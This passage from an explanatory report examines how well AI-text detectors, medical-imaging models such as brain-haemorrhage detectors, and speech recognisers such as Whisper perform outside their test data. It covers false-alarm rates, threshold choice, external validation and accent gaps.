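| Research papers | 41.5% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 15.4% |
| Peer reviews | 0.0% | 50.2% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Averaged over the five, the two detectors have similar balanced accuracies, 80% and 78%, but they make opposite mistakes. A university that tested the RoBERTa detector on research papers would see no false alarms. If it then used the detector on forum posts, it might wrongly accuse almost half of the people who wrote their own.

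The best detector in the study combined a newer language model with measures such as readability. It reached 86% balanced accuracy on the whole collection, but at the same threshold it flagged 44% of the human texts in another large dataset as AI-generated.

### How AUROC can stay high

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks AI texts above human texts, so it can't reveal a shift in scores that preserves the ranking. If every human text from a new domain scores 0.96 and every AI text scores 0.99, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.5 flags all the human texts as AI.

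In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa on nine of the ten domains in the MAGE collection, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each domain. The average AUROC was 0.934, modestly below the 0.982 of a detector trained on all ten, but the detectors gave 60% of the human texts a score of 0.95 or more, meaning near-certainty that AI wrote them. Almost all scores were close to 0 or 1, and only 69% of these confident classifications were right.

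A user can partly correct this by moving the threshold. Setting it for a given false-alarm rate requires only human-written texts from the new domain, which many users have. A university, for example, could use essays from before 2022. With 1,000 essays and a target of 1%, the standard error of the false-alarm rate would be about 0.3 percentage points. The university still wouldn't know how many AI essays the new threshold missed. In the experiment with MAGE, thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms in the left-out domain caught 59% of the AI texts on average, and 27% in the worst domain.

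Moving between whole collections, where both the generators and the kinds of text can change, usually did more damage. The table gives the share of AI texts that each detector caught with 1% false alarms:

| Trained on | Tested on peer reviews | Tested on MAGE (ten domains) | Tested on academic text | Tested on MIRAGE (five domains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
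| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| Academic text | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

The detector trained on MIRAGE caught only 4.2% of the AI texts in the academic collection at a 1% false-alarm rate, even though its AUROC there was 0.92. This can happen when a small share of human texts get very high scores. Those texts barely lower the AUROC, but holding false alarms to 1% requires a threshold above nearly all of them, which is also above most of the AI texts.

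Some detectors transferred well to new domains, which can be easier than the ones they were trained on. The MIRAGE detector did better on peer reviews than on the kind of text it was trained on, and a detector trained on MAGE identified 90% of the ChatGPT answers in a collection not used in its training.

Even these figures overstate performance, because the 1% thresholds were set on the test data, which is common practice. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) does the same in its main comparison and uses thresholds fixed in advance only in an additional experiment. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) treats results from a threshold tuned on the test domain as a ceiling on performance, and recommends setting the threshold on familiar data for a realistic estimate. A buyer who sees "95% caught at 1% false alarms" needs to know which texts were used to set the threshold.

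### Commercial products

Most of the detectors above are small models trained on a single collection. Companies can afford much more data, and some of their products do far better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago working paper, tested three commercial products and a free RoBERTa detector trained on the output of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had four language models write a counterpart to each of 1,992 human passages from six genres (news, blogs, novels, résumés, product reviews and restaurant reviews).

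Their main results use the best threshold for each product in each genre, fitted to the test passages themselves. But they also report what happens with a threshold of 0.5 for everything:

| Detector | False alarms | Missed: GPT-4.1 | Missed: Claude Opus 4 | Missed: Claude Sonnet 4 | Missed: Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
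| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| Free RoBERTa detector | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Pangram and GPTZero produced very few false positives or false negatives, without any adjustment for genre. This is strong evidence that detectors can work outside a narrow domain.

OriginalityAI missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, although its AUROC on that model's texts was above 0.98 in every genre. In the novels, for example, this happened because many of the AI-written excerpts got low scores, but the human ones scored even lower. A threshold of 0.003 separated the two groups almost perfectly, while a customer who used 0.5 would have missed many of the AI-written excerpts.

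The test has some limits as evidence for a broad claim. Half of the passages are excerpts from novels published before 2000, which few customers need to check. The human passages come from public datasets, and the companies may have trained on some of them. The sample is also small for individual genres. Pangram had no false alarms, but when a test finds none among n texts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/n. That is 0.15% for all 1,992 passages and 1.6% for the 192 résumés.

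A 2026 comparison of four products on academic papers found even larger differences. OpenAI's GPT-4o, in Deep Research mode, wrote 40 complete papers, and each product estimated how much of each paper came from AI. Pangram's average estimate was 86%, while GPTZero's and Copyleaks' were both 14%. Turnitin, which many universities use, put every paper at 20% or less. All four did well on 40 graduate theses from before ChatGPT, so they differed almost entirely in how much AI text they missed.

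GPTZero had missed at most 3% of any model's passages in the Chicago test. The company may have changed its product between the two tests, and the scoring differs, but its excellent results on reviews and novels were a poor predictor of its performance on long research papers generated by a different tool.

### What broad training can earn

*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which entrants could train their detectors on texts from eight domains and eleven generators. The organisers then tested the detectors on other texts from the same domains and generators. The best entries caught 99% of the AI texts at a 5% false-positive rate. Entries from one team that had not trained on this collection caught about 57%.

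A year earlier, *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) had introduced the same collection and used it to test 12 existing detectors. It found that unfamiliar generators, and even changes in how a generator picks its words, easily fooled the detectors. The competition suggests that those detectors failed because of their training data, and that one model can handle many kinds of text if it is trained on all of them.

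Training on the right data wasn't enough, since another RoBERTa model trained on part of the collection caught only 81%. The organisers also set a separate threshold for each domain. A customer who used one threshold for poems, recipes and news would probably get less even results.

Training on more varied data helps much less if the data leaves out the domain of use. When Shen and colleagues trained a detector on several pooled collections and tested it on another, it still did far worse than one trained on that other collection. Training on data from the right domain helped more. They trained RoBERTa to classify student theses and abstracts as human, AI or mixed. Its accuracy was 93.7% on those texts but 72.7% on essays for the IELTS English exam. Further training on a set of labelled essays raised its accuracy on the exam essays to 91.5%.

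A seller can therefore justify a fairly broad claim, but it would need to train its detector on the kinds of text it advertises and test it on each kind at the threshold customers will use. Based on the Chicago results, Pangram could truthfully advertise very low error rates on six named genres and four named generators, but neither that test nor the competition would support the claim "accurate on any text".

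### New generators and new human writing

Researchers can't test a detector on generators that don't exist yet, so they approximate a new one by leaving one generator out of the training data. The approximation is rough because the omitted generator usually dates from the same period as the others and may produce similar text. For example, Xia and colleagues found that Qwen and Solar had similar linguistic profiles, so testing a detector on Solar after training it on Qwen doesn't expose it to very different text.

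Results for individual generators can also depend on the kind of text. In the fixed-threshold experiments, a detector based on BERT caught 98% of ChatGPT's texts but only 13% of LLaMA's. All of the LLaMA texts were peer reviews, and the plain BERT detector missed half of all AI-written peer reviews, so the generator may explain only part of the gap.

The same researchers came closer to testing a future model when they ran their best detector on answers from two generations of Gemini. It caught 99.6% of answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 82.7% from the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro. They describe the second test as a harder setting, so the newer model may not be the only reason for the drop. The University of Kentucky says in its guidance that the effectiveness of AI detectors changes as companies release and update language models, often within much less than a semester.

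Retraining a detector for new models makes its old test results outdated, so an accuracy figure means little without a test date and a list of the generators tested. Workado's list of generators ended with "and more", which could include models released after any test it might have run.

Human writing also changes, but the tests use old texts because researchers can be sure that people wrote them. The Chicago passages date from before 2020, and the peer reviews and graduate theses from before ChatGPT. It would be very hard to collect thousands of texts from 2026 and be certain that no AI had contributed to them. The false-alarm rates therefore come from writing by people who had never read or used a chatbot. If people have since started to write more like chatbots, the rates for current writing could be higher.

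Many texts are now written partly by people and partly by AI. Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools should set a strict limit on false alarms, so that a detector would be unlikely to flag students who only used a tool like Grammarly to correct their writing. That is plausible, but they have no measurements for such students, because every passage in their test was either human-written or fully AI-written.

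## External validation in medical imaging

Labelled examples are much harder to get for medical models than for text detectors, because they require scans of real patients and specialists to establish the right answer for each one. Tests on data from other hospitals are therefore expensive and often small, but they match the conditions in which customers use a model more closely than most benchmark experiments do.

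### How an external validation works

A careful one goes roughly like this:

1. The researchers fix the model's version and threshold before looking at any results from the new hospital. If they adjusted the threshold to suit the new patients, they would no longer be testing the model that the developer described.
2. They include every eligible patient over some period, such as everyone who had an emergency head scan in a given three months. This keeps healthy patients, easy cases and odd cases in their natural proportions.
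3. Specialists establish the right answers without seeing the model's output.
4. The researchers run the model on the same scans, count its errors, and compare its sensitivity and specificity with the developer's figures.

A lower score on external data can have many causes. Scanners differ in their detectors and exposure settings, and hospitals process the images differently. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to identify which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from. It was right for about 90% of the images from one collection and nearly all of those from the other three, compared with 25% for random guessing. If one hospital's patients are sicker than another's, a model can predict disease partly by recognising the hospital.

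Patients also differ between collections. In the X-rays that Rafferty and Rajan used, 63% of patients in the Spanish collection, PadChest, were over 65, compared with 12% in ChestX-ray14, from a research hospital in Maryland. MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, has many intensive-care patients, whose breathing tubes and chest drains are visible in the images. Since doctors use drains to treat collapsed lungs, a model that recognises the drain will be good at finding collapsed lungs that doctors have already diagnosed. Musa, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis*, add that patients in poorer countries often have more advanced disease by the time they get a scan.

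The frequency of a disease can vary greatly between datasets. Collapsed lungs account for 10% of the labels in the researchers' subset of CheXpert, Stanford's dataset, but 0.2% in their subset of PadChest.

Hospitals record diagnoses differently. The public X-ray collections get most of their labels from programs that read radiologists' reports, and these programs make mistakes. In one case, the program labelled an image "pneumonia" although the radiologist had reported no sign of it. An external test with labels like these partly measures how well two labelling systems agree.

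A model's performance can vary between groups of patients at the same hospital. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) used notes from Boston patients' earlier admissions to estimate how likely each finding was before the X-ray. The models tended to have a lower AUROC among patients who were already likely to have the disease. The researchers can't tell whether the models had been relying on signs of the patients' medical history or whether these patients' images are harder to read. Either way, a model could perform worse on a ward of high-risk patients than it does across the whole hospital.

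### How much accuracy models usually lose

The usual reference is *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), a review of 83 studies published between 2015 and early 2021. The studies tested 86 algorithms on both internal and external data, and 70 of the algorithms (81%) did worse on the external data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

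Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop. Neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of institutions it came from had a significant effect, according to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*. The algorithms covered many diseases and types of scan, so the review could easily have missed a modest benefit from more varied data. Still, a seller can't just cite the number of hospitals in its training data as proof that a model will work elsewhere.

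They also warn against taking an improvement at face value. The algorithm that improved the most was externally tested on a public set of breast ultrasound images, which contained very straightforward examples.

Other reviews give quite different figures. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a 2022 review of research from 2015 to 2019, found that performance fell by 6% on average across 77 studies, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found a median AUROC loss of only about 0.03, but six studies met its criteria and only four of those gave both AUROCs. The largest fall in specificity, from 94% to 70%, comes from one small study of neck fractures in older patients.

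Musa and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and put the performance loss on unseen populations at 10–25%, which is a range, not a pooled average. They included only studies that explicitly addressed differences between populations. Researchers who write about this problem are likely to start with a model that has it, so the range may overstate the typical loss.

A July 2026 preprint, *Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization*, reports a median AUROC drop of 0.09 across 100 studies. Its search returned exactly 100 records and excluded none, which would be extraordinary for a real literature search, so the figure deserves very little weight.

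Comparing different models can hide a drop in performance on external data. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a 2026 meta-analysis of models that detect macular degeneration (an eye disease), found about the same sensitivity in nine studies with external validation (91%) as in five without it (90%). But the two groups of studies tested different models, and those in the first group might have scored even higher on their own hospitals' data.

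A typical published model probably loses a few hundredths of AUROC at a new hospital, and a sizeable minority lose much more, but nobody has measured this on a random sample of products. Published losses could be too small if developers leave bad external results unpublished, or too large if researchers who study distribution shift choose dramatic examples.

### Four X-ray collections and seven networks

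Most external validations test one model at one new hospital, so it's hard to tell whether a bad result comes from the model itself or from a mismatch between its training data and that hospital's data. Rafferty and Rajan instead trained seven standard networks on each of the four public X-ray collections and tested every network on all four. They first kept only images taken from the same angle and matched the labels across collections for six categories: pneumonia, collapsed lung, enlarged heart, lung cancer, fluid around the lungs, and "no finding".

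The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the six categories and the seven networks:

| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | Tested on CheXpert (Stanford) | Tested on ChestX-ray14 (Maryland) | Tested on PadChest (Spain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| CheXpert | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

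Geography is a poor guide to how well a model will perform at another hospital. Models trained on images from Maryland did fairly well on images from Spain, and vice versa. Models trained on images from Boston did barely better than guessing on images from Stanford, even though both hospitals are American and the same program labelled their images. Such a poor result suggests that the images differed in some basic way, perhaps in how they were processed, and not just in the patients they showed.

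Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the losses depended more on the pair of datasets than on the choice of network. The average AUROCs across the 12 external combinations support this, ranging from 0.51 to 0.82 by dataset pair but only from 0.57 to 0.66 by network.

Individual results are much less consistent. Among the networks trained at Stanford and tested in Spain, one had an AUROC of 0.88 and a closely related one had 0.54. The researchers trained each network only once per collection, so some of these gaps may come from randomness in training, which D'Amour and colleagues found can greatly affect performance on unfamiliar data. The PadChest results are also noisy because the selection has only 48 images of collapsed lungs. A tenth of the selection was set aside for testing, so about five of those images would be in the test set, and they determine a sixth of each average.

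### A threshold from the old hospital

For each category, Rafferty and Rajan chose the threshold that worked best on held-out images from the training collection, then kept it for the other three. They argue that this is realistic because hospitals can rarely reset the thresholds of a model they bring in. Here is what happened to one network, ResNet50, when it moved from Boston to Spain:

| | MIMIC-CXR (internal) | PadChest (external) |
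|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.873 | 0.841 |
| Sensitivity | 88.6% | 89.9% |
| Specificity | 88.3% | 24.7% |
| F1 | 0.867 | 0.348 |

The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false flags + missed cases)

The network ranked the Spanish patients nearly as well as the Boston ones and caught about as many positive cases. But its scores were generally too high for the old threshold, so on average it wrongly flagged about 75% of the images that lacked a given finding, up from 12%. Reporting only AUROC would have hidden this increase, because AUROC measures ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold.

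A new threshold could fix much of the problem. If the scores of positive and negative cases follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.841 allows a threshold with both sensitivity and specificity at about 76%. The hospital would need some labelled cases of its own to find this threshold, and a product that lets it change the setting. No threshold would help in the Boston-to-Stanford case, because the model could hardly rank the patients.

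Across the whole experiment, F1 fell more than AUROC did, but the two falls aren't directly comparable. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5, so a fall from 0.86 to 0.52 means the model lost almost all its ability to distinguish images with a finding from those without. F1 also falls when a disease is rarer, even if the model reads the images just as well. The internal F1 of 0.867 also looks too high, because the sensitivity and specificity in the table, combined with the frequency of each finding in the Boston data, should give about 0.62. The large drop in specificity is better evidence of the threshold problem than the fall in F1.

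### Brain-haemorrhage detectors in use

Those networks were experimental, and companies can afford better data and more careful engineering. Detectors of intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) are a good test of whether that is enough, because several companies sell them and hospitals run them on every emergency head scan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, publishes the companies' test results.

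Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, checked one such product, RAPID ICH, at a hospital in Denmark. They took all 880 emergency head scans from three months of 2021, excluded 36 that were incomplete or badly blurred, and had two senior neuroradiologists look for bleeds in the rest. They also asked a first-year trainee radiologist to read the same scans:

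| | FDA clearance | RAPID ICH in Denmark | Trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.9% | 87.3% | 95.2% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 74.0% | 90.8% |
| Share of flags that were right | | 21.3% | 45.5% |

With only 63 bleeds in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the detector's sensitivity runs from 76.5% to 94.4%, so the true sensitivity may have been as high as the company's figure. The specificity was clearly lower than the company's figure. The detector raised 203 false alarms, more than two a day.

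The detector's flags were less often right at the Danish hospital partly because fewer scans there showed a bleed. With the sensitivity and specificity in the FDA figures, 94% of flags would be right in a test set where half of the scans show a bleed, but 56% would be right at the hospital, where 7.5% of scans did. The further fall to 21% is due to the detector's worse performance there.

Most of the detector's false alarms had recognisable causes. In 71 scans the cause was apparently a thickened membrane around the brain, and in 58 it was calcium deposits in the tissue that produces brain fluid. Both look bright on a scan, as fresh blood does. Calcium deposits become more common with age, and half the patients were over 67. The company had trained the model on scans from many kinds of scanner at hospitals in the United States and Australia, but that variety did not prevent these errors.

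The Danish result concerns version 1.0, which was current in 2021. The FDA clearance for version 3.0 lists 96.8% sensitivity and 100% specificity, and Antulov and colleagues cite a study of that version with nearly the same results in a sample where 10.7% of scans showed a bleed. The current product is therefore probably much better, but a hospital that bought version 1.0 because of its clearance figures would have been using the version that produced the Danish result.

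### A gap with several explanations

In a much larger study from Emory University in Atlanta, *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues tested a product they don't name on a year of scans. Among 48,208 scans, 3,136 of them with a bleed, its sensitivity was 81.5% and its specificity 97.4%, compared with FDA figures of 93.6% and 92.3%. Only the sensitivity was lower than the FDA figure, though the researchers describe the product's performance as worse.

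This is what a threshold that is too high for the new hospital would look like. Assuming bell curves of equal width again, a pair of sensitivity and specificity figures implies an AUROC:

AUROC = Φ((probit of sensitivity + probit of specificity) / √2)

For the Emory product, the clearance figures and the field results both imply an AUROC of 0.98. For RAPID ICH, the same calculation gives 0.98 from the clearance figures and 0.90 from the Danish results. This suggests that the Emory detector distinguished bleeds as well as it had for clearance but flagged too few scans, while RAPID ICH was substantially worse in Denmark at distinguishing blood from other bright patches.

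The mix of bleeds could also explain the gap at Emory, since sensitivity varied a lot between types:

| Type of bleed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Larger than 10 mm | 95.9% |
| Small | 75.2% |
| Acute (fresh) | 86.8% |
| Subacute | 69.2% |
| Chronic (old) | 66.8% |
| In several compartments of the head | 93.6% |
| In one compartment | 77.8% |

If every bleed at Emory was either large or small, about 30% must have been large to give an overall sensitivity of 81.5%. The same detector would have reached the FDA's 93.6% on a test set in which 89% were large. If the seller intends the product only for fresh bleeds, 86.8% is the fairer figure to compare.

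Labelling errors could also account for a good part of the gap. The researchers had GPT-4o extract the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, because 48,208 scans were too many to review by hand. In their check of 100 reports, it was right about 96% of those with a bleed and 97% of those without. But bleeds are rare, so even a low error rate on scans without one could add many false bleeds to the labels. If GPT-4o had wrongly marked just 1% of those 45,000 scans, about 450 of the 3,136 scans labelled as bleeds would not show one. The detector would appear to have missed nearly all of these, and its real sensitivity would be about 95%. Labelling errors probably don't explain the whole gap, because the detector did worst on small and old bleeds, which are hard to see.

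### Four products that held up

*Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions for intracranial hemorrhage*, published by a hospital in Seoul in July 2026, tests the detectors on 436 of the hospital's emergency scans. None of the companies had used the hospital's scans for training or internal tests. Three neuroradiologists determined the correct diagnoses, and 52 scans showed a bleed. The detectors' sensitivity ranged from 85% to 92%, and two had a specificity of 99% or more. The three that output a probability each had an AUROC of at least 0.96.

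The sensitivity is no better than the Danish figure and, being based on 52 bleeds, is about as uncertain. False alarms were less common, at least for the best two products.

One likely reason is the choice of scans. The Seoul team excluded 179 of its 615 scans (29%), compared with 4% in Denmark. It left out follow-up scans, patients with part of the skull removed, bleeding tumours, bleeds of mixed age, and scans with a lot of movement or metal. Many of these exclusions fit the products' intended use, and earlier studies had made similar ones. But surgery and tumours caused 24 of the false alarms in Denmark, and the detector performed worst on old bleeds at Emory. A hospital that sends every head scan to the detector will include scans of such patients.

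The products were also newer than RAPID ICH 1.0, and the Korean regulator had approved all four, so Korean patients and scanners were presumably not very different from those they were developed on. The hospital used two scanners from one manufacturer. With so many differences at once, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Like the other detectors, these still did worse on small bleeds, missing 17–35% of them and none of the large ones.

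The study is good evidence that commercial detectors can work at a hospital that supplied no training data. A truthful advertisement based on it would have to mention the exclusions.

### Wider tests or local ones

Researchers mostly agree that internal tests aren't enough, but they disagree about what to add. Many want more and broader external validation. Rafferty and Rajan think tests across institutions should be standard practice, and Musa and colleagues want standardised external test sets that include data from poorer countries.

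Others doubt that a test at one hospital can show whether a model will work at another. They think each hospital should check a model on its own patients before using it, and keep checking. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues make the underlying point in the title of their paper, "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model."

The X-ray experiment is good evidence that success in one external validation may not carry over to other hospitals. A company that trained on the Maryland images and validated its models in Spain would have found an average AUROC of 0.82 and might have felt ready to sell them, but the same models scored 0.51 at Stanford. A large sample doesn't solve this problem if it all comes from one health system, as Emory's 48,208 scans do. A model that did well at 30 randomly chosen hospitals could still fail at up to 10% of all hospitals (the 95% confidence bound),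 and companies don't choose their test hospitals at random.

The test is worth repeating because hospitals replace scanners and companies replace models. RAPID ICH, for example, went from version 1.0 to 3.0 before the Danish results were published. Averages can also hide poor performance. In the OODSelect experiments, models with better internal scores did worse on most of the X-rays from a new collection.

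Local validation takes a lot of work. To estimate a sensitivity of about 87% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 174 patients with a bleed. In Denmark, where 7.5% of scans showed one, finding that many would take about 2,300 scans, or eight months of emergency patients, and specialists would have to read every scan. The hospital would have to repeat the process for each new version of the model, and a small hospital might never finish.

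Specificity is much easier to check because most patients are healthy. A hospital can even learn something without labels, by counting how many scans the detector flags. Based on the FDA's figures and the Danish frequency of bleeds, RAPID ICH should have flagged about 12% of scans, but it flagged 31%. Staff could have noticed this within a few weeks, although counting flags wouldn't reveal which bleeds the detector had missed.

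A model can be validated externally and also tested at each hospital. Suleman and colleagues ask for both local testing and external validation on varied groups of patients, and Antulov and colleagues want hospitals to evaluate a product's effects before installing it. A company that advertises to all hospitals needs external validation even if each hospital does its own testing. If external validation has found typical failures, such as those involving calcium deposits, hospitals also know what to look for in their own tests.

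### Reporting results by similarity

A 2026 proposal tries to get more out of each external validation. When a model does worse at a new hospital, the overall score doesn't show whether it fails on all kinds of patients or only on those unlike the ones it learned from. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, suggest reporting the two groups separately:

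1. The developer trains an autoencoder on its own patients' data. This is a network that compresses each patient's record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It gets good at rebuilding typical records and remains bad at unusual ones.
2. The new hospital runs its patients through the autoencoder. The error in the rebuilt record measures how far each patient is from the developer's data.
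3. The researchers choose a cut-off, divide the patients into similar and dissimilar ones, and report the size of each group and the model's performance on it.

The developer can share the autoencoder without sharing any patient's data, and the hospital doesn't need to know the right answers to find out how many of its patients are dissimilar.

Researchers used the records, rather than images, of 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals to predict which patients would die within 30 days of receiving a new heart valve through a catheter. In each round, they trained a simple model on data from four hospitals and tested it on the fifth. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival).

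At four of the five hospitals, the model scored worse in ordinary external validation than in the internal test. When the researchers reweighted the new patients to match the original ones, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of the four, so the model still worked for patients like those it was trained on. The gap persisted at Hospital 5, possibly in part because doctors there reached the heart through the leg in only 56% of patients, compared with 80–95% elsewhere.

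The model performed markedly worse on the dissimilar patients at every hospital. Two of the hospitals had few such patients, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that a hospital like these could use the model as it is if software flags those patients and withholds predictions for them. The other three had a substantial number, and the researchers would adapt the model before using it there.

Some of that difference may be an artefact of the Brier score, which tends to be higher when more patients die, and unusual patients may well be sicker. A model that correctly gives everyone a 3% risk scores 0.029, while one that correctly gives everyone an 8% risk scores 0.074 and looks more than twice as bad. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, because patients become less similar gradually.

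If the method works for scans, a seller could make a narrower and more useful claim by reporting separate accuracies for patients who resemble those in its data and patients who don't, and by giving hospitals a tool to count how many of each they have. But similarity is harder to define for images. Rafferty and Rajan's network could identify almost every PadChest image as coming from that dataset, so a strict measure might class all of them as dissimilar to the Maryland images, even though models trained in Maryland still had an average AUROC of 0.82 on them. A useful measure would have to ignore differences that don't affect the diagnosis, and developers can identify those differences only by testing on labelled scans from other hospitals.

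## Speech recognition outside its test sets

Testing a speech recogniser on new data is much cheaper than testing a brain-scan detector, because any careful listener can write down what a speaker said. Researchers have built many test sets this way, from recordings as different as audiobooks and dinner parties. The results include some of the best evidence that varied training data can make a model useful in many settings, but also clear examples of models that perform well on average and worse for particular groups of speakers.

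### Two models with the same score

For years the usual test of speech recognition was LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of audiobook readings. In 2015, researchers put the human word error rate on its easier recordings at 5.8%, and by 2022 the best model had reached 1.4%. Yet models trained on LibriSpeech still made many more errors than people on other kinds of recording. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) points out that the two scores measure different abilities. People transcribe the audiobooks without training on them first, so their score reflects how well they handle unfamiliar data, while the models are tested on recordings from the same collection they trained on.

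Radford and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, trained a model called Whisper on 680,000 hours of web audio that already had transcripts. They compared it with wav2vec 2.0, a model that had learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech and had the same error rate on the easier LibriSpeech recordings. Then they ran both on 13 other test sets, including these:

| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
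| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech, easier) | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech, harder) | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| Interviews with African American speakers (CORAAL) | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Dinner parties (CHiME-6) | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Average of the 13 other test sets | 29.3% | 12.8% |

A buyer who saw only the first row would have no reason to prefer either model. The two would lie on different lines in the kind of plot Miller and colleagues drew for images. Even the smallest Whisper model, which had an error rate of 6.7% on the easier audiobooks, roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on other recordings.

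Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Radford and colleagues came closer to isolating it by training the same medium-sized model on different amounts of their web audio. Its average error rate on English fell from 30.5% with 3,400 hours to 10.9% with 54,000 hours. The full 680,000 hours lowered it by only one more percentage point.

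The scoring slightly favoured Whisper. Before counting errors, the researchers removed harmless differences such as "you're" for "you are", using rules they developed by looking for cases where ordinary scoring penalised Whisper unfairly. Compared with an independent set of rules, theirs helped Whisper noticeably more than other models on three collections, but made little difference on most.

Whisper also handled noise better. Many of the LibriSpeech-trained models beat it on recordings with little background noise, but all of them did worse than Whisper when the researchers added pub chatter more than a tenth as powerful as the speech.

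### What "zero-shot" means

Radford and colleagues call these tests "zero-shot" because they didn't train Whisper on the training portion of any of the test collections. That doesn't mean the tests fall outside Whisper's training distribution. The web is full of audiobooks, talks and interviews, so Whisper probably trained on many recordings of the same kinds, and perhaps on some of the same recordings. The researchers checked for overlap between training and test transcripts only for the TED talks, where they thought the risk was higher.

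Outsiders can't check by removing recordings and retraining, as researchers did with CLIP, because OpenAI hasn't published Whisper's training audio. The European Open Source AI Index lists the model's data sources as not fully documented. The training data for a later version, large-v3, is even harder to trace. According to Microsoft's model catalogue, that version trained on 1 million hours of web audio and another 4 million hours that an earlier Whisper had transcribed.

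Across languages, Whisper's error rate halved, on average, for every sixteenfold increase in the amount of training audio in a language. The amount of audio accounted for 83% of the variation in error rates between languages (on logarithmic scales). If a similar pattern holds across kinds of speech, Whisper should do worst on those that rarely appear online with a transcript. Conversations between doctors and patients are a likely example because they are confidential.

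Hugging Face's *Whisper* page describes the models as generalising well to "many datasets and domains" without further training. The test results support that claim, but a hospital can't tell from them whether the models will generalise well to its own consultations.

### The same words from different speakers

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam et al., 2020) tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The study compared 2,141 snippets from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and the gap was large for every product. If a transcript is unusable when more than half its words are wrong, 23% of the transcripts for Black speakers were unusable, compared with 1.6%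 for white speakers.

The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so word choice didn't explain it. The researchers concluded that the cause was how the systems handled pronunciation.

The interviews with Black and white speakers came from different collections, so differences in recording could also have contributed to the gap. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because error rates also varied within the collection of interviews with Black speakers. The median was 20% in Rochester, New York, where speakers used few features of African American English, and 38% in Princeville, North Carolina, where they used many more. Rochester's rate was close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento.

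Those products are long out of date. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer ones had closed the gap. They ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025, including several versions of Whisper and Google's Chirp 3, on eight sets of recordings of people speaking English in different accents, often as a second language. For each set, they measured the gap in error rate between a standard accent and the accent with the highest average error rate.

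Averaged over the 16 recognisers, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points between Irish and standard southern British English to 26 between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream US English. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. One of those was the Vietnamese-accented set, and the recogniser that did best on it still had a gap of 10 points.

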